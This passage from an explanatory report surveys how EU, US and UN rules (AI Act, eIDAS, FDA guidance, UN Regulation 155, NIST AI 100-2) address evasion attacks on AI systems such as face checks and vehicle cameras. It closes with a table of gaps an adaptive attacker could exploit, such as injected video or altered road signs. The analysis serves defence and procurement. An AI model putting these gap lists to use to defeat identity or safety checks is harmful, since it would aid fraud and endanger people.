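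The military exemption covers systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The reasons for it include member states' responsibility for national security and the role of public international law in defence (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*). Because of the word "exclusively", the exemption does not cover police use of software that a company sells to both armies and police forces.

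### Evasion is not an "unacceptable risk"

The Act's "unacceptable risk" category consists of the practices that Article 5 prohibits, as the Council of the EU explains. The list on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring emotions at work. The 2026 amendment added AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Some online accounts wrongly state that the category includes evasion attacks, but none of these practices is an attack on a detector.

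The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by their use and requires high-risk systems to resist evasion. One of its prohibitions mentions manipulative and deceptive techniques, but it concerns AI systems that manipulate people, not evasion attacks. A person who fools a face check may be guilty of fraud or another crime under national law.

### A deadline for remote identity checks

A separate EU law, the eIDAS regulation, covers electronic identification and trust services, including companies that issue legally recognised electronic signatures. Many of these companies check new customers by video. Singal (2026) reports in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* that they have until the end of 2026 to have their systems tested against presentation and injection attacks and the matcher's performance measured. A specification from ETSI, another European standards body,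 sets out the details. Biometric Update reported in *unissey levels up biometric injection attack detection certification* that the specification was on track to require high-level certification for both kinds of attack.

These rules are much more concrete than Article 15, because a laboratory can test whether a company meets them. They also cover some of the remote identity checks that the AI Act leaves out of its high-risk class. An online shop that is not a trust service provider does not have to meet them, even if its face check works the same way.

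### Medical devices in the United States

Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-capable medical devices to plan for cybersecurity. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company seeking approval must show how it will find and fix vulnerabilities after sale, and must list the software components in the device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* recommends a threat model, security testing and controls that protect the integrity of data. The guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it must still satisfy the statute.

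Most of this concerns ordinary computer security, which would help against the attack that Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated on a hospital's unencrypted scans. The FDA's January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices deals with models more directly, and lists evasion, poisoning and model theft among the threats that AI may introduce. Neither document sets a minimum accuracy under a computed attack. An insurer's software for approving claims is generally not a medical device, so the FDA's rules might not cover the fraud that Finlayson and colleagues feared.

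### Vehicles under UN Regulation 155

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. The United States does not apply it. Under the regulation, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system and a separate approval for each vehicle type. It must assess the risks, test its protections before approval, monitor for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

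It is uncertain how far the regulation covers evasion attacks. It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Its annex of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. Aiming a laser at a lidar is fairly similar. A sticker on a stop sign is less similar, because it touches no part of the car and the camera records it correctly. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could include the sticker, but the regulation prescribes no test in which a car drives past a sign with a sticker on it.

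### A common vocabulary from NIST

NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, defines attacks and describes known defences and their limits, so that regulators, laboratories and manufacturers can mean the same thing by "evasion". It is voluntary and creates no duties, and NIST does not certify products against it. A vendor that claims to "comply with NIST AI 100-2" has therefore shown only that it uses the terms. A buyer could still use the taxonomy in a contract to specify which attacks the vendor must test and what the attacker is assumed to know in each case.

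### What an adaptive attacker could still try

The table compares these requirements with attacks that someone who knew the rules might choose.

| Standard or law | What it asks for | What an attacker could try |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Error rates for each type of fake tested | A new material, or an injected video |
| CEN/TS 18099 and the ISO/IEC 25456 draft | Resistance to injected samples | A fake shown to the camera, or an attack rated above the level of the evaluation |
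| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate measures against crafted inputs | A stronger attack than the provider thought appropriate to test |
| eIDAS and ETSI | Presentation, injection and matcher tests | The same check at a company outside the rules |
| FDA rules | Security planning, testing and updates | A perturbation or camera angle chosen before the device records the image |
| UN Regulation 155 | Risk assessment, testing and monitoring | A change to the road instead of the car |

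A laboratory has some advantages over a criminal, such as access to the developer's documents. But at the substantial level it has 25 person-days for all its work, including the report, while a criminal can keep working after certification and needs only one method that works. A buyer can narrow this gap by asking for a new test after every major update, using attacks the vendor has not seen. The FDA's and the UN's requirements for monitoring after sale also help, but only if somebody notices the attack.
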